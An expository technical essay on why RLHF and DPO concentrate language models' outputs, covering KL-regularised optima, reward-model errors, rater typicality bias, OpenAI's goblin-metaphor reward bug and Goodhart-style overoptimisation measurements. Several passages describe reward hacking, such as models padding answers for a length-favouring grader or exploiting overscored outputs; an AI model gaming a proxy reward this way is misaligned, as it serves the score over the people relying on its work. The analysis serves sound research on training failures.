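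Without a penalty, no set of fixed scores can make 10% per digit the unique optimum, because equal scores leave every distribution tied and unequal ones rule out the lower-scoring digits. This is a reason to reject the possible objection that a reward is wrong by definition if it leads to an unwanted distribution. The score would have to depend on how often the model already gives each digit. The KL penalty has this effect, since Korbak and colleagues show that it amounts to adding β(log π_ref − log π) to the reward, where π is the model's own probability.

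With a KL penalty, fixed scores can produce any distribution that gives every output some probability. The required reward is β × log(intended probability / reference probability), plus any constant. In the digit example, 7 would need a score 1.79β below the others. Since 7 is as good a digit as any, that lower score would correct for the reference model's bias toward 7 rather than measure quality. A reward that measures only the quality of each output can therefore give the wrong distribution even if it is perfectly accurate, with or without the penalty.

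The claim about what developers want is easier to dispute. It holds for the random digit, but it fails for the sum if only the final answer matters. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that tasks such as translation and summarisation offer a case for caring only about the single best output. They give two reasons for keeping a full distribution anyway.

The first is uncertainty. The way a model spreads its probability over several answers can indicate how unsure it is, whereas a collapsed model looks equally certain whether it is right or wrong. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, found evidence of this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model and has the same optimum as RLHF. On two multiple-choice tests, the DPO model's confidence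 matched its accuracy less closely than the starting model's did. Versions trained with a larger weight on entropy had a closer match than the starting model.

The second reason is decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into an answer. The most likely text is often a poor one, and methods that use the whole distribution can improve on it. In self-consistency, for example, a developer samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer. If each sample independently has a 60% chance of giving the correct answer, 408, and otherwise gives 398, a majority vote over 25 samples is right about 85% of the time. If the model had collapsed onto one answer, all 25 samples would be the same and voting would not improve accuracy.

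Both are reasons to leave some probability on wrong answers, which the filtered model would remove. They assume that the model may be wrong, so they don't apply to questions it reliably gets right. The maths results of Slocum and colleagues fit this. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but a higher-entropy version beat it by 10% on the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts at each.

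### When training reproduces preference shares

Preference matching has a simple relation to β. If a share p of people prefer answer a to answer b, an accurate Bradley-Terry reward model gives the two answers a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). Putting this gap into the odds formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*_\beta(a)}{\pi^*_\beta(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

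When the reference model gives both answers the same probability, setting β = 1 makes the odds p to 1 − p, so training reproduces the preference shares. The table shows how a smaller β raises the majority answer's probability above its preference share.

| People who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
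| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues, who give the 80% example at β = 0.1, say that β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1 in RLHF and DPO. They also imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. If the reference model gives the four policies equal probability, β = 0.5 raises the leading policy's probability to 81%, and β = 0.1 raises it to 99.996%. The calculation assumes that the votes fit the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options.

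They overstate the point when they argue that the optimum would choose one of two synonyms nearly all of the time even if people have no strong preference between them. If people are exactly indifferent, the optimum keeps the reference odds, and a 51% preference becomes only 60% at β = 0.1. The claim holds only with a stronger preference, a smaller β or a reference model that already favours one word.

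Xiao and colleagues place more emphasis on the reference model. They use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. In the tea example, the reference model favours tea 90/10 and people favour it 70/30, so even at β = 1 the optimum gives tea 95%. No positive β can bring it back to 70%, because a large β leaves it near 90% and a smaller one pushes it higher. If the reference model had favoured coffee 90/10, the optimum at β = 1 would give tea only 21%, even though most people prefer it. A small β therefore overweights the majority, while a lopsided reference model can distort the shares in either direction. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL with other common divergences does not remove this bias.

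They also sampled pairs of responses from two small models and found that the reference model usually gave one response almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were far more even. They suspect that differences in length cause this, since every extra token lowers a text's probability. The lopsided odds are weak evidence that minority opinions disappear, because a short text and a long text that both praise tea would produce the same odds, and an opinion's probability is the sum over all the texts that express it.

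Both papers repair the objective by changing the weight on entropy. The KL penalty is the difference between two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The KL divergence from the reference model is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y), minus the model's own entropy. The cross-entropy is large when the model writes texts that the reference model finds unlikely. The usual objective gives both terms the weight β. Slocum and colleagues keep β for the cross-entropy and give the entropy its own weight, α. At the optimum, this raises the reference odds to the power β/α and the preference odds to the power 1/α. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the tea example gives 74%, compared with over 99.99% when both weights are 0.1.

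Xiao and colleagues go further and drop the cross-entropy, leaving reward plus entropy with a weight of 1. They prove that this entropy term is the only penalty that gives exact matching, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum.

Exact matching over all possible texts failed in practice. OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, reached a perplexity of 2,344, meaning each token was about as predictable as a choice among 2,344 equally likely ones. Standard RLHF gave a perplexity of about 7. Xiao and colleagues suggest that meaningless texts caused the failure because they vastly outnumber meaningful ones. If a nonsense text scores 20 points lower than a sensible one, it is about 485 million times less likely, but a trillion nonsense texts for every sensible one would still have nearly all the probability. Their revised version applies matching only to texts to which the reference model assigns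 enough probability.

Slocum and colleagues got their best results with α between β and 1. They suggest that exact matching does worse partly because the ratings are noisy. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in their dataset, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. Overweighting the majority then works like a majority vote, which helps when a few raters slip on 17 × 24 but does harm when raters have different preferences about tea. It isn't possible to tell from the comparisons alone which kind of disagreement they contain.

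### Near relatives of over-concentration

A model that always answers 7 when asked for a digit is over-concentrated, but it isn't hacking the reward, because 7 is a valid answer. A model that pads its answers to score higher with a grader that favours length is hacking the reward, even if it pads them in many different ways. Both problems can occur together, as when a model keeps repeating one phrase that the grader scores too highly. Goodhart's law, that measures fail once they become targets, concerns the gap between the proxy and the true reward.

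Low entropy is a poor test of over-concentration because entropy doesn't depend on the intended distribution or on which differences matter. Suppose two models each have ten equally likely replies to the digit request, and so have the same entropy. The first model's replies share the same wording but each give a different digit, while the second model's replies all give 7 in different wordings.

| Model | Entropy over texts | Entropy over digits | Probability of 7 |
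|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, one wording | 2.30 | 2.30 | 10% |
| One digit, ten wordings | 2.30 | 0 | 100% |

Their entropy over texts is the same, but only the second model is over-concentrated on the digit.

Entropy per token can also be low when a model's answers remain diverse. If a model chooses evenly among ten proof strategies at the start of a 1,000-token answer and every later token is certain, its average entropy is only 0.0023 nats per token. In a related result for Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues report that at β = 1, one version of their revised method matched the reward model's preferences more closely than standard RLHF did (a divergence of 1.57 versus 2.23), even though its entropy was lower (0.79 versus 1.05).

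Sameness across prompts is separate from sameness within one prompt, since the objective and its optimum apply to one prompt at a time. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short web overview, describes chatbots that have a recognisable style and write rhymed poems when asked for unrhymed ones. A model could write a wide variety of poems for each prompt and still rhyme all of them, or it could write the same poem every time it gets a given prompt but use a different style for each prompt.

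Jain and colleagues likewise distinguish sameness within a model from sameness between models, and other researchers call the second kind algorithmic monoculture. If ten models each always recommend the same restaurant, but no two recommend the same one, the group is varied even though each model may be over-concentrated. If ten models all match the 70/30 split on tea, their distributions are identical, but none is over-concentrated by the standard of preference matching. *Generative AI mode collapse* suggests that models become alike partly because developers train new ones on text from ChatGPT, and the new models pick up its habits even without RLHF of their own.

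## How errors in the reward decide which outputs win

In the target distribution, a reward difference multiplies the odds between two outputs by the same factor whether it reflects a difference in quality or a scoring error. When β is low, an error too small to notice can therefore determine which of several equally good outputs gets nearly all the probability.

### Random errors among equally good outputs

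Suppose a prompt has a million outputs that are equally good and equally likely under the reference model. With a perfect reward, the target would keep them equally likely at every β. Now suppose the reward model adds an independent Gaussian error to each score, with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.1. A developer would need about 1,500 comparisons of the same two outputs to detect the change in predicted preference caused by an error of 0.1.

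A given output gets the same wrong score every time it is graded. If the error changed with each grading, it would average out and the optimum would stay the same.

Write ε_i for the error of output i. Its probability under the target is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\varepsilon_i/\beta}}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_j e^{\varepsilon_j/\beta}$$

and the entropy of the target is

$$H = \log S - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i p_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

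Both terms have simple approximations. For a Gaussian error, the average of e^(ε/β) is e^(σ²/(2β²)), so with N outputs log S is about ln N + σ²/(2β²). Weighting a Gaussian by e^(ε/β) moves its mean from 0 to σ²/β and leaves its width alone. The average error of an output drawn from the target is therefore about σ²/β, which makes the second term σ²/β². Subtracting gives

$$H \approx \ln N - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}$$

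and the effective number of outputs is the exponential of this.

| β | σ/β | Effective number of outputs (formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 607,000 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 135,000 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 44,000 |
| 0.03 | 3.3 | 3,900 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 4 |

At β = 0.05, the average error under the target is 0.2. The trained model's average score rises by 0.2, but its outputs are no better than before.

The entropy in the formula reaches zero when σ²/(2β²) equals ln N, which happens at

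$$\beta = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2 \ln N}}$$

or about 0.019 in this example. At that point the average error, σ²/β, would be 0.53, which is roughly the largest error that a million draws contain. For any smaller β, the formula would need outputs with larger errors than any that exist, so it stops applying and the target settles on the few highest scores.

The threshold is also close to the average gap between the highest and second-highest scores, which is about 0.02 here. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.02 makes the top-scoring output e^20 times as likely as the next one. One arbitrary output then has nearly all the probability, although a million others are just as good.

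Having more good outputs gives little protection, because the threshold depends on the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from a million outputs to a trillion lowers it only from 0.019 to 0.013. With e^1000 outputs, about what a model produces if it writes 1,000 tokens with an entropy of 1 nat each, the threshold is 0.0022, still above the 0.001 that DeepSeek used.

### The same calculation in physics

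This is equivalent to the random energy model from statistical physics. *The Random Energy Model* (Derrida, 1980) proposed it as a solvable simplification of a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms interact with random strengths. The model has 2^n energy levels, drawn independently from a Gaussian whose variance is proportional to n. A system at temperature T occupies a level of energy E with probability proportional to e^(−E/T). Replacing E with the negative reward and T with β gives the target distribution above. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) draws the same correspondence for KL-regularised training in general, with the reference model's probabilities as the starting weights.

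In these terms, Derrida's critical temperature is σ/√(2 ln N). Above it, the entropy follows the formula, and below it, the system is "completely frozen" in its lowest-energy state. The change is sharp only when the number of levels is infinite. For a finite number, Derrida shows that the corrections shrink very quickly above the critical temperature, shrink slowly below it, and behave irregularly at it.

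A million outputs is few enough that the formula needs correcting at small β. At β = 0.02 it relies on errors of around 0.5, but about three-quarters of the time a million draws contain no error larger than that. Placing the million errors at their typical positions instead gives an effective number of roughly 100, not 4, with about a fifth of the probability on the highest-scoring output. The same calculation gives about 5,000 at β = 0.03, and at β = 0.05 the formula is accurate to about 1%. The table's last row therefore shows only that the effective number is very small compared with a million.

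The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend. Derrida calls it a crude approximation even for magnets, and a reward model probably gives similar scores to two wordings of the same joke. Suppose the million outputs are 1,000 jokes in 1,000 wordings each, and every wording of a joke has the same error. There are then only 1,000 independent errors, and the threshold rises to 0.027. At β = 0.02, which is below this threshold, the target concentrates on a few jokes but includes every wording of each, so its effective number of texts is still in the thousands.

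A verifier's mistakes have a different effect because it gives only two scores. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, note that checkers for mathematics can misread an answer and usually ignore the intermediate steps, and that unit tests for code are always incomplete. If 10% of the reference model's outputs are correct and another 2% are wrong but pass, then at a low β one output in six is a wrong one that passed. These errors don't concentrate the target on a single output, because the outputs that pass keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. Rejecting correct answers does reduce variety. If the checker rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar format, the target drops that format altogether, and a developer who looks only at the pass rate won't notice.

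### Raters who favour familiar text

Random errors in the reward favour arbitrary outputs, but the winners are predictable when the errors come from a taste that raters share. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people prefer familiar, easy-to-process text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological findings such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have encountered often.

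To put the bias into the reward, they use the reference model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is:

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Here α is the strength of the bias. Dividing this reward by β and taking the exponential turns the second term into a power of the reference probability, and the target becomes

$$\pi^*_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

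The target therefore raises the reference odds between two equally good outputs to the power 1 + α/β instead of preserving them. The table shows this effect for α = 0.5, using the earlier request for a random digit, where the reference model is six times as likely to answer 7 as any other digit.

| β | Exponent | An output twice as likely becomes | Probability of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Reference model) | 1 | 2 times as likely | 40% |
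| 1 | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 62% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 64 times | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 51 | 2 × 10^15 times | over 99.99% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the effect to lowering the sampling temperature. An exponent of 6 corresponds to a temperature of 1/6, but training applies the exponent to the probability of the whole output and makes the change part of the model.

Collecting more comparisons can reduce random error in a reward model, but it doesn't remove the effect of a taste that the raters share. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, even a reward model that estimates the raters' preferences perfectly reproduces their liking for conventional answers. Whether this counts as an error in the reward depends on what the developers want. If they want a model that writes varied stories, a reward that matches the raters' taste can still be the wrong one.

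#### How large is the bias?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They computed each response's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see how well the difference in log-probability predicted which response the raters found more helpful.

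The estimates were 0.57 with the Llama model and 0.65 with the GLM model, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times higher odds of winning. A second fit, on all 28,283 pairs with correctness as a separate predictor, gave lower values of 0.46 and 0.49.

They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and checked how often a base model gave the winning response the higher likelihood. It did so 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These checks did not control for correctness. The result also does not reflect human judgements alone, because GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

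The existence of the bias is fairly well supported, but its size in the formula is doubtful, because the fit used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. If the reward contains α times the average, the exponent for a response of L tokens is 1 + α/(Lβ). For a response of 200 tokens and α = 0.57, that gives 1.03 at β = 0.1, 1.29 at β = 0.01 and 3.9 at β = 0.001. The large exponents in the table would apply to a one-token answer such as a digit, if the estimate carries over to answers that short. For responses of ordinary length, the measured bias should sharpen the target strongly only at the smallest values of β.

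Part of α may also reflect real quality. One of two equally correct responses can be clearer or better organised, and a base model may well give it a higher probability. In the fit, that higher probability would count as bias.

Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as a more fundamental cause of collapse than the training algorithm. But the exponent contains both α and β, so the bias has little effect when β is large. The bias also cannot explain a loss of variety in runs where the only reward comes from a rule-based verifier, because no rater judges the outputs.

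Their prompting experiments also do not establish the cause. When they asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it gave the same joke about a flat tyre each time, but when they asked for five jokes with a probability for each, it gave five different ones. Across creative writing tasks, such prompts produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as plain requests. The trained models could evidently still produce varied answers, but did not do so when asked for a single answer. Typicality bias could explain this, but so could any other process that narrows the answers to ordinary requests.

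### Preferences that look certain

In both cases so far, a developer can limit the damage by raising β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes an error for which this doesn't work.

The Bradley-Terry reward gap between two outputs is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the preference for the winning output, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The gap is 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, so those 0.9 percentage points add as much to it as going from 50% to 91%. If the preference is unanimous, the gap is infinite and stays infinite when divided by β. The target therefore gives the losing output zero probability at every β, and the KL penalty has no effect on the choice.

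Small samples are often unanimous. If 80% of people prefer answer a to answer b, three raters will all choose a about half the time, and a sample of one rater is always unanimous. Suppose the reference model gives the two answers equal probability and β = 1. Training on an accurate reward would then produce a model that gives a 80% of the time, but a reward that fits a unanimous sample exactly puts all the probability on the answer the raters chose.

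The same overconfidence makes less difference at a low β, because at β = 0.1 even an accurate 80% preference leaves b with almost no probability. Overconfident data are most harmful at moderate values of β, where the penalty would otherwise have kept some probability on the minority answer.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain why standard RLHF often avoids the worst of this. Developers regularise the reward model, which discourages extreme scores and keeps it from reaching the infinite gap that would fit the data best. This underfitting protects the language model, but DPO lacks the protection because it has no separate reward model. Even in RLHF the protection is only partial, since with a reward gap of 5 the language model still puts 99.3% of the probability on answer a at β = 1.

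They illustrated the problem with three outputs, comparing each pair once. Output a beat b and c, and b beat c. DPO moved all the probability to a at every regularisation strength they tried. DPO also removes any output that loses all its comparisons. They expect this second problem to be more common with real data, because most outputs appear in very few comparisons and many never win one.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose using the preference probability itself as the reward, instead of its log-odds, which caps the reward gap between outputs. With two equally likely outputs and a unanimous preference, the preferred output gets 51% of the probability at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. β therefore controls the distribution again, though a small β still concentrates it. They tested this only on toy problems with three or four outputs and left language models to later work.

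The infinite gap is harmful when the preference is a matter of taste or when a few ratings represent a whole population, but not when raters unanimously reject a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

### Errors that do no harm, or help

The calculations above concern the exact optimum. Training moves towards it step by step, and some reward errors do not matter along the way. Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises during training.

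Their proofs cover a simplified setting with one prompt and a finite set of outputs. The model is a linear softmax policy, in which each output's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Training follows the exact policy gradient in very small steps, with no KL penalty. The results therefore apply to the path of training, not to the target at a given β.

When the outputs share no features, the score that determines an output's probability changes at a rate equal to

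$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\,\bigr)$$

where r̄ is the model's current average reward. An output gains quickly only if it is already likely and also scores above the average. Two sorts of error are harmless as a result. If the proxy reward for an output is wrong but still below the model's starting average, the output loses ground anyway, and the mistake usually costs nothing unless that output was the best one. An error on a very rare output also has almost no effect, because the factor π(y) is tiny.

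The result about rare outputs conflicts with the optimum at a low β, where even a very rare output can win. Suppose an output has a reference probability of one in a billion and a score that is too high by 0.1. At β = 0.001, the error multiplies its odds by e^100, so it wins easily. In practice, a run that samples a few answers per prompt will probably never produce that output, so it can't learn to exploit the error. The same applies to the million-output example, where training can reward only the overscored outputs it samples. However, Shang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the output's starting probability is low enough, and the required probability shrinks exponentially with training time.

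A familiar harmful error is giving a bad output the highest score. Shang and colleagues add that giving a bad output a middling score can also delay training if that output is common at the start, even though the best output still scores higher.

Beneficial errors are the most surprising category. In one simulation, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and everything else has −1. If the best output starts with a probability of 0.1% and the mediocre one with 10%, the average reward is about −0.82. The mediocre output's score then grows 89 times as fast as the best output's, mainly because it is 100 times as common. The model soon produces the mediocre output almost every time, which raises the average reward to nearly 0.8. Training then stalls because the best output has an advantage of only 0.2 and is even less likely than it was at the start.

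If the proxy reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the model skips it and learns the best output directly. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best output is rare enough at the start. The result depends on how the outputs are related. If the best and mediocre outputs have similar features, learning one can help the model learn the other, so the mediocre output does not necessarily delay learning the best one.

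A "beneficial" error here is one that makes the true reward rise faster, but it can also make outputs less varied. In the earlier three-output example at β = 0.1, B is nearly as good as A and has 62% of the probability. If the reward model wrongly scores B at 0, A gets more than 99.9%. This kind of error may speed up the search for the best output, but it also removes a good alternative from the target.

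Shang and colleagues also tested the classification on real models. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward, and compared two ways of predicting which reward model would work best. The usual measure, ranking accuracy, is the share of comparisons in which the preferred output scores higher. Their revised version ignores a mistake when all the less preferred outputs score below the language model's average. The revised measure usually predicted better, but its correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to rare outputs didn't consistently help. The theory identifies a weakness in ranking accuracy, but it is still far from predicting what a particular reward model will do.

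A second test compared two rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints. One gave partial credit of 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions in which partial credit succeeded on an uneven pair and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the model's initial chance of meeting each constraint doesn't by itself determine which reward works.

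### Goblins in ChatGPT

Training finds reward errors most easily when they are attached to a common feature of the text, because the model produces that feature often enough for the reward to reinforce it. OpenAI describes an example from its own products in *Where the goblins came from*. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit partly to the training of "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. The company had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them.

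The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality wrote 2.5% of responses but accounted for 66.7% of the mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many per response as in other responses. OpenAI has since withdrawn the personality and removed the faulty reward.

The odds formula shows how a modest bonus could have such an effect. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers contain a creature metaphor, and each of those answers receives an extra 0.05 in reward. The target raises their share to 3.4% at β = 0.04 and to 60% at β = 0.01. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's models may have developed this tendency under quite different settings.

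The formula cannot explain why the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality, because it treats each prompt separately. A bonus that applies only to that personality should leave the optimum for other users unchanged. The Decoder attributes the spread to a feedback loop during training. Because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, behaviour rewarded in one setting can also appear in others.

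The case is good evidence that an unnoticed reward can change what a widely used model writes. It is weaker evidence of over-concentration, because a model can mention goblins in many otherwise different explanations. Developers still trace such habits largely by investigating after they appear. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers could test their explanations against measurements.

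## Goodhart's law and its relation to over-concentration

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. Most people now quote a later version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward training turns the proxy reward into a target. The true reward may rise with the proxy at first and then level off or fall. Overoptimisation is training beyond that point. Overoptimisation and over-concentration both tend to get worse as β falls, so they are easy to confuse.

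### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking high scores also picks lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: the highest scores lie outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship. If longer answers were better throughout a reward model's training data, it may keep raising the score with length long after extra text has stopped helping.
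- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, yet padding an answer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the measure. The usual illustration, which may not be true, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

These often occur together. A model that pads its answers could be an extremal and a causal case at once.

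### What the regressional formula predicts

Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is an independent error with mean zero. If both are Gaussian, the expected true reward of an output with score u is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + (u - \mathbb{E}[V])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Suppose V has mean 0 and variance 1, and X has variance 0.25. The fraction is then 0.8, so an output that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 2.4. The score exceeds the expected true reward, and the gap grows with the score, but outputs with higher scores are still better on average.

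The same is true of the target distribution. Because V and X are independent, the factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). The true reward therefore has the same distribution as it would under a perfect reward at the same β, and the error only adds to the KL from the reference model. At β = 0.5 in this example, the average true reward is 2, the average error is 0.5, and the KL is 2.5 nats, compared with 2 for a perfect reward. The average true reward in this Gaussian model grows in proportion to the square root of the KL.

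Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest of the four Goodhart effects to beat and advises "just use Bayes". The two claims are compatible because the Bayesian correction makes the forecasts accurate without changing the ranking of the outputs. The correction here multiplies every score by 0.8, which in KL-regularised training has the same effect as raising β by 25%.

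This cannot be the only thing wrong with a proxy, because measurements show that the true reward does fall as the proxy rises, which this problem alone would never cause.

### The founding measurement

Human ratings are too expensive to track true quality closely during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

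They optimised the proxy score using reinforcement learning with PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs, and using best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n does not change the model's parameters, and its KL from the starting model depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL, and R for the gain in gold score over the starting model, the fitted curves are

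$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - c' \log d)$$

Here a, c, a′ and c′ are positive fitted constants. The paper writes them as α and β, which are unrelated to the KL temperature. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Its formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small d.

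Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. The formula then predicted the result well when they ran n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This makes the best-of-n formula better supported than most fitted curves.

Larger proxies did better, mainly because the loss coefficients c and c′ shrank smoothly with size. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter language model gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

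Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given proxy score. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation between methods, although it works well within a single method.

Gao and colleagues link the coefficients to the four types. They interpret the amount by which a falls short of the proxy score's slope as the regressional effect, and expect the loss term to come mostly from extremal failures, as the model moves away from the reward model's training data. These are interpretations of the curves, since they did not sort the bad answers by cause.

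#### The KL penalty as early stopping

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" varies the weight on the KL penalty and finds that the gold score depends only on the KL the model has reached. A larger penalty makes the run settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping the unpenalised run early would. Of the paper's results, this is the hardest to reconcile with the usual account of RLHF.

The penalised runs got a higher proxy score at the same KL. This is expected in theory, because the target distribution has the highest average proxy reward of all distributions at the same KL from the reference model. But the gold score did not rise with the proxy score.

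Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO's clipping limits changes to the model even when β is zero, so the runs without a KL penalty were still regularised. The gold model was a substitute for people, so the curves leave out any mismatch between its scores and what people want.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference methods such as DPO also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, SLiC (a related method with a different loss) and IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed to keep the KL penalty effective when preferences are unanimous, running each at seven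 values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset, and the researchers used the win rate as a proxy for true quality.

Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model reached high KL values and deteriorated almost at once. Win rates declined least with IPO, and little or not at all at 6.9 billion parameters. This result provides some of the language model evidence that the original work on IPO lacked.

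Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as their curve, so the data give little reason to prefer the logarithmic form.

A toy case in the same paper shows one way this can happen. A prompt has three possible answers. One rater prefers the first to the second, another has the opposite preference, and nobody rates the third. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two, so it is equally low for a model that splits its probability evenly between them and for one that concentrates almost all of it on the third. In a small simulation with sequences of choices, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

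### Newer measurements

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer models to study how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained on up to 300,000 comparisons and tested on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each.

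They first prove a ceiling. If true rewards are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, no method that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL of K can raise the average true reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to a point, a larger KL budget brings a larger possible gain. After that, only more data can help, and slowly: √(log M) rises by just 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000.

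For the smallest proxy trained on noise-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, and a curve in log M explained 99.0%. A curve in √M explained 80%, and a straight line 57%. With noisy labels, the log M curve fitted the same proxy slightly better than the √(log M) curve. These results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

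Aouad and colleagues also reweighted the 8,192 answers by the exponential of the proxy reward, which approximates the target distribution directly, without training. The peaks followed the same pattern as under best-of-n. The limit on the true reward therefore does not depend on the details of reinforcement learning.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) report results from PPO and GRPO training runs on a model with half a billion parameters, without a KL penalty and averaged over five seeds. Their proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs.

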